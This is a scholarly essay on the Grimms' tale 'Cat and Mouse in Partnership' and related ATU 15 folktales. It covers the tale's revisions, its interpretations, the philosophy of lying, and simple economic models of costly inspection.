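# The Grimms' "Cat and Mouse in Partnership" as a fable of deceptive reporting

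## The tale, its revisions and its closing line

"Cat and Mouse in Partnership" (*Katze und Maus in Gesellschaft*) is a German animal tale, the second in Jacob and Wilhelm Grimm's *Kinder- und Hausmärchen* ("Children's and Household Tales"). Scholars cite it as KHM 2. A cat and a mouse set up house together and store a pot of fat for the winter. The cat secretly eats the fat in three visits and explains each absence with an invented christening. When the mouse works out the truth, the cat eats her. Folklorists class the plot as ATU 15, the Aarne-Thompson-Uther index number for tales in which a partner steals shared food by pretending to be a godparent.

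Most readers know the tale from the seventh edition of 1857, the last published in the brothers' lifetime. Margaret Hunt translated that text into English in 1884, and Standard Ebooks' *Cat and Mouse in Partnership* reprints her translation.

### The story in the 1857 edition

The cat gets to know a mouse and talks so much about her love and friendship that the mouse at last agrees to share a house. The cat says they must store food for the winter, and that a little mouse who ventures everywhere will end up in a trap. They buy a pot of fat but don't know where to keep it. After long thought, the cat suggests the church, because nobody dares to take anything from there. They put the pot under the altar and agree not to touch it until they need it.

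Before long the cat craves the fat. She tells the mouse that a cousin has had a son, white with brown spots, and has asked her to be godmother and hold him at the font. The mouse tells her to go, and says she would like a drop of the sweet red christening wine herself. The cat has no cousin, and she goes straight to the church, licks off the top of the fat, and spends the rest of the day on the roofs and in the sun. In the evening the mouse asks what name the child got. "Top-Off," says the cat. The mouse finds this very odd and wonders whether it is usual in the family. The cat answers that it is no worse than Crumb-stealer, the name of the mouse's own godchildren.

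A second kitten follows, with a white ring round its neck. The cat eats half the pot and comes home with the name Half-Gone, which the mouse offers to bet is not in the calendar of saints' days. The third kitten is black with white paws. By now the names, which match the amount of missing fat quite closely, have made the mouse thoughtful, and the cat tells her that such fancies come from sitting indoors all day. The cat finishes the pot while the mouse cleans the house, then returns at night, full and fat, and reports the name All-Gone. The mouse calls it the most suspicious name of all, shakes her head, curls up and goes to sleep.

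Nobody invites the cat to a christening after that. In winter, when there is nothing left to eat outdoors, the mouse proposes a visit to the pot. The cat replies that the mouse will enjoy it about as much as sticking her dainty tongue out of the window. They find the pot in its place but empty. The mouse now understands and begins to recite the three names. The cat warns her that one more word will get her eaten, but the third name is already on her lips. As soon as she says it, the cat springs on her and swallows her. The narrator closes the tale with "Verily, that is the way of the world."

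### Company, housekeeping and godparents

The German title has a commercial sense that some translations lose. Gary V. Hartman (1994), in the notes to *Cat and Mouse In Company*, explains that *Gesellschaft* can mean a business, as in "The John Smith Company", as well as a social group or the company one keeps. Hunt's "Partnership" is closer to the first sense. Jack Zipes, a later translator, chose the second with "The Companionship of the Cat and the Mouse", and Ralph Manheim avoided the choice with "The Cat and the Mouse Set Up Housekeeping". *Wirtschaft*, the word for what the two animals agree to run in common, has a similar double meaning, covering everything from housekeeping to trade and industry. Hartman thinks the story emphasises the economics of a shared household. The plot supports this reading, since the animals quarrel over something they bought together for a stated purpose,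 on the understanding that neither would touch it early.

Translators also disagree about the cat's sex. The cat claims to be a *Gevatter*, a word that comes from *Vater*, "father", so Hartman writes "godfather" and claims not to know why others write "godmother". One reason is that the mouse calls the cat a *Freundin*, a female friend, in its last speech in the 1857 text. This is not conclusive, since the German nouns for both animals are feminine whatever the sex of the creature, and the speech may simply follow the grammar. But *Gevatter* is also weak evidence for a male cat, because it appears in the tale only in set phrases without an article (to ask someone "zu Gevatter", to stand "Gevatter"), where it names a role more than a man. "Godmother" reads naturally in Hunt's translation, which calls the cat "she" throughout, and the choice doesn't affect the plot.

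### From Gretchen Wild to the printed book

The tale was among the earliest the brothers collected. Their manuscript collection of 1808 contains a shorter version, which they got from Gretchen Wild (1787–1819) of Kassel, where the brothers lived. According to an account of the project's origins hosted by the bookseller Lehmanns, the poet Clemens Brentano asked Jacob Grimm in 1806 to collect folk songs for him, and soon afterwards folktales, and recommended the young Wilds and the young Hassenpflugs as sources. The two sets of siblings became the most productive contributors once the brothers were collecting on their own. Brentano's friend Achim von Arnim then urged the brothers to publish, and the first copies, from a print run of 900, appeared in Berlin on 20 December 1812.

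The 1812 text can't be assumed to be Gretchen Wild's own words. In *„Redensarten des Volks, auf die ich immer horche“*, a study of the proverbs in the collection, Lothar Bluhm and Heinz Rölleke (2020) warn that the brothers took down an oral telling more or less word for word only in exceptional cases. Nobody can say with certainty how much Jacob or Wilhelm had already added by the time a tale reached their manuscript. Comparing the printed editions is safer because it shows how the editors changed their own earlier text, however much of that text came from the teller.

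### What changed between 1812 and 1857

In *Cat and Mouse in Partnership*, Donald Sauter compares the first and final German versions word by word. He finds the tale heavily edited, with more detail and colour in the later version, but holds that the story itself "is not altered or augmented". He is right about the order of events, since the three absences, the three names, the threat and the killing are all in the 1812 text. But the revision does change how much of the story is the cat's doing.

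The change is clearest in the opening, where the two animals make every decision together in the 1812 version and the cat makes almost all of them in the 1857 version. In 1812 a cat and a mouse want to live and keep house together. They provide for the winter, buy the fat, and put it under the altar until they need it, because they know no better or safer place. In 1857 the cat courts the mouse, who "at length" gives in, and the cat then raises the matter of winter and chooses the church. The cat herself also states the rule that neither will touch the pot, which was only the narrator's remark in 1812, so she breaks her own word when she breaks the rule.

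The text leaves it unclear whether the later cat planned the theft from the start. Her declarations of love and her choice of a hiding place away from the house look like preparation. But her craving begins only after the pot is in the church, and the narrator calls her warning about traps "good advice", with no clear sign of irony. A reader can take her for a schemer or for a glutton who meant well at first. The question hardly arises in the 1812 version, because its cat arranges nothing alone.

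The two editions also treat the lie differently. In 1812 the cat asks to go to the christening, the mouse agrees, and in the next sentence the cat walks straight to the church and licks off the top of the fat. Readers have to work out for themselves that there was no christening. The 1857 narrator says outright that it was all untrue, that the cat had no cousin and that nobody had asked her to be godmother, so readers can no longer share the mouse's uncertainty.

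The largest additions concern the mouse's doubts. In the first edition, of 1812, she remarks that Top-Off is a strange name she has never heard, and the cat doesn't reply. In the last edition, of 1857, she asks whether the name is usual in the cat's family, and the cat answers with an insult, since the name Crumb-stealer (*Bröseldieb*) attributes theft to the mouse's side of the household. Before the third absence, the 1812 mouse says that these curious names make her thoughtful, "but just go ahead", in Sauter's English. By 1857 this permission has been replaced by a speech in which the cat says that the mouse sits at home in her dark-grey coat and broods because she never goes out by day, although the cat had earlier told her that going about was dangerous. When the cat comes home from the third visit, she anticipates the mouse's objection and tells her that this name will please her no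 better than the others.

The mouse has different faults in the two versions. In the first, the mouse is an equal partner who notices something and lets it pass. The mouse in the second version notices more and asks more, but loses the argument each time because the cat has an answer ready.

### The last line

The 1812 tale ends when the cat swallows the mouse. The final version adds the sentence *Siehst du, so gehts in der Welt*. Hunt's "Verily" makes it sound like scripture, but the German is more conversational and uses the familiar singular "you", perhaps for a child. Hartman's "You see? So it is in the world" is closer.

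Roland Borgards (2017), in *Märchentiere*, an essay on the animals in three of the Grimms' tales, dates the closing line to the sixth edition of 1850 and cites page 9 of the first volume. Sauter's comparison shows only that the line was absent in 1812 and present in 1857, because it skips the five editions in between. The preface to the sixth edition gives some indirect support for Borgards's date. Bluhm and Rölleke quote Wilhelm Grimm there as saying that he had continually tried to work in the sayings and peculiar idioms of the people, "auf die ich immer horche" (for which I always keep an ear open). However, the preface describes a habit of many years, and the quoted sentence mentions no particular tale. The date of 1850 is plausible, but it rests on Borgards's reference.

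If it is right, Wilhelm gave the cat her initiative at least thirteen years before he added the moral. Borgards quotes the tale from the third edition of 1837, and the cat's speech about providing for the winter already appears there in its later form.

Wilhelm collected turns of phrase in his own copies of the book, including "busy as a mouse in childbed", which Bluhm and Rölleke trace to his handwriting. The closing line is one of several general maxims the tale gained between 1812 and 1857, and the only one that isn't the cat's. After the second visit she reflects that nothing tastes better than what one eats oneself. Before the third she says that all good things go in threes, and afterwards that one has some peace once everything is eaten up. By the end a reader has learned to distrust this tone of worldly wisdom, which the narrator then adopts in the closing line. That line can be read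 as a sigh over the mouse or as another of the cat's excuses, and nothing in the text settles which.

### People in masks, animals, or both

Borgards builds much of his argument on this sentence. He calls it a passe-partout, a frame that would fit the other two tales in his essay just as well, and he points out that it is elliptical. In full, it would mean that this is how things go among animals, and among people too. From there he reads the tale in three ways.

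The usual reading treats the animals as people in disguise. The cat is a person who wins someone's trust and abuses it, and the mouse is a trusting person. Borgards does not think this reading is wrong, and the text gives it plenty of support, with christenings, godparents and wine, a household to keep clean, and a last line about "the world". But he objects that it makes the animals disappear without asking what they contributed. People have often told stories of trust and fraud without animals, and he argues that a cat adds more than liveliness. The reader first takes what the animals do as a picture of human conduct. Then, because animals can represent it, the human conduct starts to look natural too. Betrayal seems to be in the nature of betrayers, as hunting mice is in the nature of cats.

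This warning about the tale is especially useful, and the plot shows where the slide happens. Cats eat mice by instinct, but instinct does not explain why this cat invents cousins and keeps up a story for three christenings. She has lived with the mouse for months without harming her, and kills her only when the mouse is about to finish a sentence that exposes the cat. The death looks like predation, and "that is the way of the world" covers predation well enough, but the same words also cover the months of lying.

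Borgards's second reading takes the animals literally. He argues that animals too form bonds of trust that cut across the ordinary relations of power, and sometimes exploit those bonds, so the tale may convey something about cats and mice as social creatures. He draws on recent research into animal behaviour, including ravens that can pretend to pretend, and on Jacob Grimm's argument in *Reinhart Fuchs* (1834) that animal tales preserve an old knowledge of animals from a time when people lived closer to them. The revisions to the tale support this reading more than he mentions. In the 1812 version, the cat strolls round the town after her first theft, as a person might. In the later version, she walks on the roofs, stretches in the sun and wipes her whiskers whenever she thinks of the fat, and the mouse rolls herself up before she sleeps. The cat thus became more like a real cat, even though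 the revisions also gave her a suitor's speeches. The literal reading is weakest in explaining the deceit at the centre of the story, which depends on a human ceremony and on names that mean something.

The third reading stops trying to separate the two. The pot stands under an altar, and from the first paragraph the animals live in a world people built and deal with each other through human institutions. The trap, which Borgards does not mention, would support his case equally well. He argues that such a mixed society contains no pure nature that could explain social behaviour, and no pure society that could explain nature. The closing line then means only that the two are mixed like this everywhere. That is a strained account of what a narrator says to a "you" after a mouse has died, but it does answer the first reading, which relied on an untouched nature to excuse the betrayal.

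### Jungian readings

Hartman holds the diploma of the C.G. Jung Institute in Zürich and has a background in depth psychology, but his notes on the tale discuss its words and don't interpret its plot. In *The Loose Leaf Fairy Tale Book* (1998), he calls fairy tales the polished products of archetypal themes, the recurring patterns that Carl Gustav Jung believed all human minds share. On this view, a translator should keep to the literal image. Hartman therefore translates Top-Off as "Skin Off", which describes exactly what the cat does to the fat, and *Gelüste* as "cravings", though he says the word can also mean appetite or lust. "Cravings" puts desire at the front of the story, but Hartman doesn't explain what the desire stands for.

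Tomasz Małyszek (2024) gave a full Jungian interpretation in *Grimms Volksmärchen "Katze und Maus in Gesellschaft" tiefenpsychologisch gedeutet*. He applies Jung's theory of psychological types, which sorts people partly by whether their energy turns outward to the world (extraverts) or inward (introverts). In *Zum Inhalt und zur Struktur des Bandes Märchen und Gesellschaft*, the introduction to the same volume, Katarzyna Grzywka-Kolago (2024) specifies that the cat is the extraverted and the mouse the introverted "sensation type", a person who lives chiefly by sense impressions. Małyszek reads the ending as the inevitable triumph of instinct over socialisation.

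The contrast of types is well supported. The cat goes out, eats fat and stretches in the sun, while the mouse stays in, tidies and puzzles over odd words. The cat comes close to drawing the contrast herself when she blames the mouse's fancies on never going out, though that speech is one of the later additions, and the contrast is fainter in 1812. The triumph of instinct is harder to accept, because this cat satisfies her appetite *through* socialisation. She asks leave, pleads a family duty that she cannot decently refuse, and comes home with the news a godmother would bring. Borgards's warning should also make a reader question the word "inevitable", and Małyszek lists Borgards's essay among the references.

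## How the cat's reports deceive the mouse

After each absence, the cat tells the mouse where she has been and what the child was named. Her account is false every time. The name is also false, since there is no child, but it correctly describes the state of the pot. The table is based on the 1857 text.

| Visit | Pretext | Fat left | Name reported | The mouse's objection | The cat's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
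| First | A cousin's son, white with brown spots | All but the top | Top-Off | The name is odd; is it usual in the cat's family? | It is no worse than Crumb-stealer, the name of the mouse's godchildren |
| Second | A child with a white ring round its neck | Half | Half-Gone | She has never heard it and bets that it is not in the calendar | None at first. When the mouse brings up both names again before the third visit, the cat says that she has fancies from sitting at home |
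| Third | A black child with white paws | None | All-Gone | It is the most suspicious name of all, and she has never seen it in print | Given in advance: the name will please her no better than the others |

Each name describes how much of the pot the cat has emptied so far. In Hunt's English the cat "devoured half the pot" on the second visit, which could mean half on top of what she had already eaten. The 1812 German, which Sauter prints in *Cat and Mouse in Partnership*, is clearer, because there she eats until the pot is half empty. Half-Gone therefore describes what has gone from the pot in total, not how much she ate on that visit, and a listener who understood the names would know each evening how much was left.

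A christening gives the cat a good excuse to leave the house. As she points out before the second visit, she can hardly refuse to be godmother. Each time she asks for leave, she also asks the mouse to stay and mind the house, which keeps the mouse away from the church. The feast also explains a full stomach. In a Norwegian version on SurLaLune Fairy Tales, a bear asks a fox where he got so fat, and the fox says he was at a christening. The Grimms' cat comes home from her last visit visibly fatter, and the mouse asks only what the child is called.

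### Lies, misleading truths and the three names

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives four conditions for a lie under the traditional definition. The speaker must make a statement, believe it to be false, address it to another person, and intend that person to believe it. The cat's story about her cousin meets all four, and it would still be a lie if the mouse hadn't believed it. Deception, however, requires the hearer to end up with a false belief or, on a slightly wider definition, to keep one she would otherwise have lost.

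People can also deceive by telling the truth. Jennifer Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, defines a deliberately misleading statement as a true one that the speaker uses to lead the audience into a false belief. Philosophers also call such a statement a palter. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him the night before.

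The cat palters once, misleading the mouse with a true statement. When she returns from the first visit, the mouse supposes that she has had a merry day, and she answers, "All went off well." This is true of her theft at the church, but the mouse thinks she means the christening.

The names are harder to classify. When the cat answers the mouse's question with "Top-Off," she is saying that the family gave the child this name, and she knows that no family did. This looks like a lie, but some philosophers think that a statement about something that doesn't exist is neither true nor false. On this view, a childless beggar who says that all his children need medical attention is trying to deceive but isn't lying, provided that he himself regards the statement as neither true nor false. The same reasoning would clear the cat of lying when she names the child, but her earlier claim that the child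 existed would still be a lie. Other philosophers in the encyclopedia's survey would count the name as a lie too, since they require only that the speaker does not believe the statement to be true.

The names are best described as lies with a double meaning, whose second meaning truly describes something the mouse hasn't asked about. They are not palters like Mary's reply, which misleads John because it is true and he draws the wrong conclusion from it. The mouse is misled because she believes the child exists. The truth in "Top-Off" plays no part in misleading her, and it gives her a chance to discover what the cat has done.

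The mouse asks only about the child, so the cat never has to make a false statement about the fat. Even when the mouse finally proposes a visit to the pot, the cat answers accurately that the mouse will enjoy it as much as sticking her tongue out of the window.

The cat lied outright about the christenings, so she is fully responsible for the mouse's false belief, even on an argument that sometimes divides the blame between speaker and hearer. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* summarises this argument, which Saul discusses in her 2012 book on lying. Jonathan Adler, interpreting Kant, holds that a liar is fully responsible for the hearer's false belief, whereas someone who merely misleads shares the responsibility with a hearer who drew her own conclusion. Saul replies that a mugger is no less guilty when the victim has wandered through a dangerous district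 with a bulging wallet. The reviewer is not fully persuaded, because a misled hearer has to form the false belief herself, while the victim of a mugging needn't do anything. Their disagreement is about misleading, so it doesn't reduce the cat's responsibility for her lies, whether or not the mouse was prudent to ignore the clues.

### What the mouse checks

The mouse does question the cat's reports, but she checks only whether each word is a proper name, by considering whether it is used in the cat's family, listed in the calendar or found in print. A name from the calendar would have passed, even with just as much of the fat gone. An odd name is also weak evidence of a lie, because a family may have strange taste. The christening wine the mouse had asked for would have been a better test, but the tale never mentions it again.

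The mouse's last question, "All-gone; what can that mean?", is the right one, but she then goes to sleep. The German spelling shows when she finally understands that the names are descriptions. While the cat is reporting, both editions print *Hautab*, *Halbaus* and *Ganzaus* as single words, as names would be. When the mouse recites them over the empty pot, both editions print each as two words: *Haut ab*, *halb aus*, *ganz aus*.

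The cat answers the mouse without offering any evidence that a christening took place. The remark about Crumb-stealer is a counter-charge, and the speech about sitting at home is ridicule. With All-Gone, the cat predicts the mouse's objection and dismisses it in advance, so when she does object, she only confirms the prediction.

The deception does not depend on them, however. In the shorter early text that Ashliman (1999) translates in *Cat and Mouse*, the mouse gets none of them and still loses the fat. In both versions, the mouse does not look in the pot until winter.

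### When looking in the pot would pay

A calculation shows how suspicious the mouse would need to be before a trip to the church made sense. The tale gives no numbers, so suppose for illustration that the pot holds 12 portions, 6 of which belong to the mouse, and that 10, 6 and 0 remain after the three visits. Let *p* be the mouse's probability that the cat is stealing, and let *c* be the number of portions she would give up to avoid the trip. If the cat is stealing, it will go on to empty the pot; otherwise, it will leave the pot alone.

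If the cat is honest, the trip gains the mouse nothing, because she would have had her 6 portions in winter anyway. If the cat is stealing, a trip after the first or second report saves all 6, provided that the mouse can carry them off safely. The expected saving is 6*p*, so inspection pays when

6*p* > *c*.

With *c* = 1, checking is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 1/6, so a mouse who thought there was one chance in five that the cat was stealing should go and look.

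The calculation also sets a deadline for the mouse to inspect the pot. She loses nothing by waiting from the first report to the second, since her full share is still there, and she gains another name to think about. If she waits for the third, she will recover nothing. She can't see this deadline from the house, but she could have learned from the name Half-Gone that exactly her own share remained.

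All this assumes that a mouse can safely catch a cat stealing. Suppose instead that the cat, once exposed, attacks with probability *q*, and that an attack costs the mouse a further *L* portions, a figure large enough to include any rescued fat that she doesn't live to eat. The condition becomes

*p*(6 − *qL*) > *c*.

With *q* = 0.5 and *L* = 20, the expected loss from an attack is 10 portions, and the bracket comes to −4. Inspection therefore leaves the mouse worse off on average than staying at home, however sure she is, and the surer she is, the more she loses on average by going. With *c* = 1, going to the church leaves her an average of 3 portions worse off if *p* is 1/2, and 5 portions worse off if she is certain.

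Better detection would therefore not help this mouse. Even if she decoded "Top-Off" on the first evening, she would have no reason to go and confront the cat, though she might have a good reason to move out. Protection would change the result. If she is certain of the theft and *L* stays at 20, inspection is worthwhile once *q* falls below 1/4.

Speaking endangers the mouse more than looking does, since the cat attacks only once she has recited the names. She might have run a smaller risk by going alone and quietly moving her share, at least until the cat's next visit. Instead she goes with the cat, after the third theft and apparently without a witness. She thinks she is going to eat and doesn't know that she is making an inspection. By then the pot is empty, so she takes the risk and gains nothing.

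The calculation doesn't explain why the mouse stayed at home until then. Nothing in the text suggests that she feared the cat before the threat, and she seems to have stayed because she trusted her.

### Costly inspection with a court behind it

Economists have a standard model of a partner who cannot see the outcome without paying to look. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Robert Townsend (1979) considers two parties, one of whom has an uncertain income that the other cannot directly observe. For example, a firm that has borrowed from an investor may alone know how its project turned out. The investor can learn the truth only through an audit, which is costly but always accurate. Before the result is known, the two agree on which results will lead to an audit and what the firm will pay in each case.

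Townsend asks what such a contract must look like to give the firm no reason to misreport. If the payment without an audit varied with the reported result, the firm would always report whichever result cost it least, so that payment must be a fixed sum. The firm must also be willing to request an audit when the contract requires one, so the payment after an audit, plus the cost of the audit, must be less than the fixed sum. Under some further assumptions, Townsend proves that the best such contract requires audits only when the result falls below a certain level. This contract closely resembles an ordinary loan, because the firm pays a fixed amount when it does well, and defaults and is audited when it does badly.

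In this model, the informed party asks for the audit because proof of a bad result reduces what it owes. The cat has no such reason, since a look in the pot would prove her debt. She also causes the bad result herself by eating, whereas bad results in Townsend's model come from bad luck.

The tale differs from Townsend's model most importantly in enforcement. In the model, once an audit has revealed the result, the firm pays what the contract requires. Anne Villamil's *Financial Contracts and Enforcement* (2005) lists the model among the early ones that assume perfect enforcement by an outside "court". The mouse eventually learns the truth as completely as any auditor could, but no court makes the cat repay her or stops the cat from killing her.

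Later work drops the assumption. In *Optimal Contracts when Enforcement Is a Decision Variable* (Krasa and Villamil 2000), enforcement is costly and optional. As Villamil explains the model, the lender first sees what the borrower pays voluntarily and then chooses whether to go to court, and the court can't reach whatever the borrower has hidden. Once the cat has eaten the fat, the court would have nothing to transfer, and the mouse would pay court fees for no return. The tale ends worse than the model can, because the lender can lose only money, while the cat eats the mouse.

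Townsend also considers random audits and finds that they can do better than a fixed rule, because the threat of an audit keeps the informed party honest with fewer audits. The threat works only if getting caught carries a penalty. In Townsend's example, a firm caught understating a good result keeps nothing. Suppose, again for illustration, that stealing the mouse's share is worth 6 portions to the cat, that the mouse checks with probability *r*, and that the penalty for being caught is worth *F* portions. Theft leaves the cat worse off on average when *rF* > 6. A penalty of 60 would deter her if the mouse checked slightly more than one time in ten. But the mouse has no means of punishing the cat, so even constant checking would not deter her.

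### Why would a liar leave clues?

A competent deceiver would arguably not choose these names. The cat could have said the child was called Johann, and the mouse would have had nothing to puzzle over. If this objection holds, the tale exaggerates how much a victim can learn by listening carefully.

This is right as a point about realism. The telling names are a convention of the plot, and they turn up with other animals and other food. *The Fox Steals the Butter* (Ashliman, 2000) collects six versions of ATU 15 from Europe and America. The Norwegian fox reports the names Just-begun and Half-eaten. In the Ukrainian *Godmother Foxy Loxy*, a vixen stealing honey reports Beginning and Middling, and when the bear finds the first name odd, she says the priest chose it. The names let listeners enjoy a joke that the victim doesn't get. The 1857 cat may enjoy it too, since she says "Hautab" *ganz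 trocken*, "quite dryly".

The objection also affects how much the mouse should have concluded from the names. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 1 in 20 chance of theft, or odds of 1 to 19. To reach the threshold of 1/6, or odds of 1 to 5, she needs evidence 3.8 times as likely to come from a thief as from an honest godmother. If thieves usually pick ordinary names, one strange name may fall well short of that, and she was reasonable to accept the name Top-Off. Accepting Half-Gone as well is harder to excuse, because honest christenings are unlikely to produce two names in a row that could both describe a pot.

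If the cat said "Johann", the mouse's estimate would stay at 1 in 20 however closely she listened. Even with no risk of attack, a trip to the church would then be worthwhile only if she counted the trouble of going as less than 0.3 of a portion. Her best defence would be to keep the pot in the house, where she could easily check it, but in the 1857 version the cat suggested keeping it in the church.

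## How the thief escapes blame in other versions

The thief in this type of tale usually denies the theft and blames someone else, but the Grimms' cat does neither when the mouse finds the pot empty. In *The Types of the Folktale*, Aarne and Thompson (1973) call type 15 "The Theft of Butter (Honey) by Playing Godfather". In their summary, a fox pretends that someone has invited him to be a godfather, and steals the butter that he and a bear have stored for the winter. He then smears butter on the mouth or tail of the sleeping bear. The type's ATU title, according to the University of Colorado's *Reynard and Bruin*, is "Theft of Food by Playing Godfather", which also covers the Grimms' pot of fat.

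The entry combines two motifs, the small units that folklorists say make up tales. In K372 the thief plays godfather, and in K401.1 he eats the victim's food and blames the victim for it. The Grimms' tale has only the first. Five other versions that Ashliman prints have both motifs or something close to them, and in each version somebody examines the evidence before the matter is settled.

### The test in the sun

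"Reynard and Bruin" is the plainest of the five, though no single storyteller told it in this form. Jacobs explains in his notes that he compiled it from studies by the Finnish folklorist Kaarle Krohn. Reynard the fox moves in with Bruin the bear, planning from the start to steal his honey. At the empty hive, the bear works out what the three names meant and tells the fox so. The fox replies that he only ever left the bear's side to go to christenings, and those were far away, so his pretext for getting to the honey is now his alibi. He suggests that the bear ate the honey himself, perhaps in his sleep, and that if they both lie down in the sun, it will sweat out of the guilty one. When the bear dozes off, the fox smears honey round his snout, then wakes him and shows him the evidence.

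In the Norwegian tale from Asbjørnsen and Moe, the fox and the bear accuse each other before the fox proposes a similar test. The bear agrees at once. He knows he has never tasted the butter, so he sleeps soundly, though he might have stayed awake if he had something to hide. While he sleeps, the fox scrapes a last bit of butter out of the tub and greases him with it.

Grease on the bear is worthless as evidence because the fox can put it there whether or not the bear is guilty. But the bear shouldn't need a test. Neither animal suggests that an outsider took the butter, so if the bear knows he is innocent, he also knows the fox is guilty. Jacobs's fox gives the bear a reason to doubt his own memory, since nobody can vouch for what he did in his sleep. The Norwegian fox offers no such reason, and the narrator concludes, deadpan, that it was the bear after all.

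The bear also sees better evidence of the theft than any of the names. In Ashliman's English text, he asks where the fox has been because the fox looks "so greasy about the mouth", and he accepts a christening as the answer. George Webbe Dasent's translation has a fat paunch instead of the greasy mouth. The fox's test compares tails in Ashliman's version and "cheeks and chaps" in Dasent's. If the greasy mouth and the tail test belong in the same story, the fox is cleverer than he seems, because his test avoids the one place where the bear has already noticed grease.

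In some versions the test works, but the thief tampers with the result. *Renart, Reynard et la zorra astuta* (de Lauzun, 2013), a thesis on how folktales change as they pass between languages, quotes a version from Aiken County, South Carolina, in which the stolen butter does run down the rabbit who ate it. The rabbit then picks up the sleeping fox and puts the fox in his own place.

Thompson, in *The Folktale*, describes a sequel, apparently known only in Russia and Yugoslavia, in which the fox swears to his innocence by touching an iron trap. The bear does the same but strikes the iron so hard that the trap catches his paws. Thompson doesn't say why he strikes so hard. It may be because his conscience is clear, in which case this is another test that is more dangerous for the honest party.

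### Stones under the butter

The Dutch fox tampers with the keg itself. He and a wolf have stolen it from a peasant and hidden it a long way from home. The fox empties it in four visits, then fills it with stones and spreads a thin layer of butter on top. The Grimms' mouse could have discovered the theft by looking in the pot, but the wolf would have had to dig beneath the butter, because the keg would have looked full and felt heavy.

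The wolf digs only when the fox invites him to a feast. They draw straws for the first serving, and the wolf wins and gets a mouthful of stones. He says that the fox ate the butter when going to the baptisms, and the fox says that the wolf ate it when he knew the fox was away. Each absence gave both of them an opportunity, so the fox can use his own trips as evidence against the wolf. The wolf never makes the good reply that the fox had borrowed his boots for every trip, saying the distance was so great. The wolf would have had to go to the butter without them.

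They fail to settle the argument and set off home. On the way they find an old horse stuck in a mire. The fox tells the wolf to tie its tail round his body and pull, and the horse, once free, runs off with him. The wolf gets home soaked, sits down with his back to the fire and falls asleep. The fox spreads butter under his tail, waits for it to melt, then wakes him and says the culprit is now clear. The wolf never agreed to a test and learns of it only when he hears the verdict.

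This wolf also has the most obvious clues of any victim in the group. After "Beginning", the children's names are Middle-of-the-Keg, Bottom-of-the-Keg and Scrape-out-the-Keg. He thinks the first is a nice name and the second is even nicer. Before the fourth trip he grows impatient and asks whether the baptisms will ever end, but only their number bothers him.

In the Scottish version, the fox accuses the wolf before the wolf can accuse him. Hector Boyd of Barra, an island in the Outer Hebrides, told the tale in 1860, and Sacred Texts' *The Keg of Butter* gives it in full. The fox suggests bringing the keg home, and when they find it empty, he says that the wolf must have been there without him. The wolf might have asked about the christenings, but instead he has to swear that he never came near the keg. The fox dismisses the oath and says he will find out at home, where he hangs the wolf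 up by the hind legs and puts a dab of butter under his mouth, as though it had run out of his belly. "I said before that it was thou ate the butter," he tells him. The planted butter now seems to confirm his earlier accusation.

The fox is just as quick with the names. When he tells the wolf that the second child was named Moolay Moolay, "about half and half", he adds that it is a queer name and that he wouldn't give it to a son of his own. The Grimms' cat also comments on the name All-Gone, but she tells the mouse that the mouse won't like it, whereas the fox sides with the wolf against the name he reports.

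### Possum's fire

The fifth version comes from the Uncle Remus stories, African American tales that the journalist Joel Chandler Harris has an old man tell to a little boy. Brer Rabbit, Brer Fox and Brer Possum are mending the roof of the shanty where they keep their provisions, and Fox's butter is cooling in the spring-house. Rabbit pricks up his ears, shouts an answer to a call that nobody else has heard, and runs off. The Norwegian fox also acts out his invitations, jumping up and bawling "yes", while the Grimms' cat only tells the mouse that she has been asked.

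Rabbit uses his wife's illness as his excuse instead of christenings. He says after his first trip that she has been taken sick, after the second that she is sinking, and after the third that he is afraid she's gone. Each report matches how much butter is left, as the christening names do in other versions. De Lauzun describes a similar Louisiana tale in which the wife's illness is at its beginning, then at its middle, and then all over. A dying wife protects the thief better than a godchild does. The mouse could remark that Half-Gone was a strange name, whereas Fox and Possum spend the dinner hour trying to comfort Rabbit.

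The third partner makes the planted evidence more useful to the thief. A bear who knows he is innocent can infer that the fox, his only partner, is guilty, but Brer Fox has two suspects. Rabbit points to tracks around the spring and says he can catch the thief if they all go to sleep. Once the others are asleep, he smears Possum's mouth with butter, eats the best of the dinner, and wakes Fox first to show him Possum's mouth. Fox, who is "kind of a lawyer", argues that Possum was the first at the butter, was the first to miss it, and has the signs on his mouth. The first two points prove nothing, since Fox himself had sent Possum to fetch the butter. Fox doesn't mention that Rabbit left work three times.

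Possum, who still denies everything, then proposes his own trial. They will build a big brush heap, set it alight and jump over it, and whoever falls in is the thief. Rabbit clears it easily. Fox scorches the tip of his tail, which is the tale's reason why foxes have white-tipped tails. Possum lands in the middle of the fire and dies.

Rabbit only had to agree to this test to escape blame, because it measures how well suspects jump. He neither designed it nor tampered with it. Martha Beckwith's note to a Jamaican version, in Sacred Texts' *The Christening*, lists other tests for food thieves in trickster tales of Africa and the Americas. Suspects jump over a fire, jump over or walk along a string, or take a purge, which is the only one of these tests connected with what they have eaten.

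The little boy protests that Possum didn't steal the butter. Uncle Remus answers that lots of people have to suffer for other people's sins, which looks very wrong but is just how things are. The Grimms end with a similar line about the way of the world, but Harris includes a listener who isn't satisfied with that answer.

### Where the tale comes from

The false blame may have more than one source. De Lauzun follows the folklorist Alan Dundes, who pointed out that African tales have their own story of stolen food, which has no christening and focuses on the treatment of the innocent victim. She thinks this story merged with the European godfather tale in America. Beckwith's note fits that view, since it treats the christening as the distinctive part of the tale and the theft of a food supply as common in Black trickster stories. But de Lauzun is wrong that the ordeal is missing from the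 Aarne-Thompson index, and that in Europe it occurs only in a small area, with examples from Spain and the south of France. The index entry includes the smearing of the bear, and in the Norwegian, Dutch and Scottish tales the thief plants butter on the victim. American storytellers could therefore have taken the episode from either continent.

Thompson thinks the godfather tale began in the northern Germanic countries, and he calls it perhaps the best known of its group outside central Europe, with versions across Asia, Africa and the Americas. He also says it appears in the Reynard cycle, the medieval fox stories that grew into a satirical epic. De Lauzun disagrees, saying it is in neither the French *Roman de Renart* nor the Latin *Ysengrimus*. Her claim is easier to check because she names the works, while Thompson cites no passage. But the tale could still appear elsewhere in the cycle.

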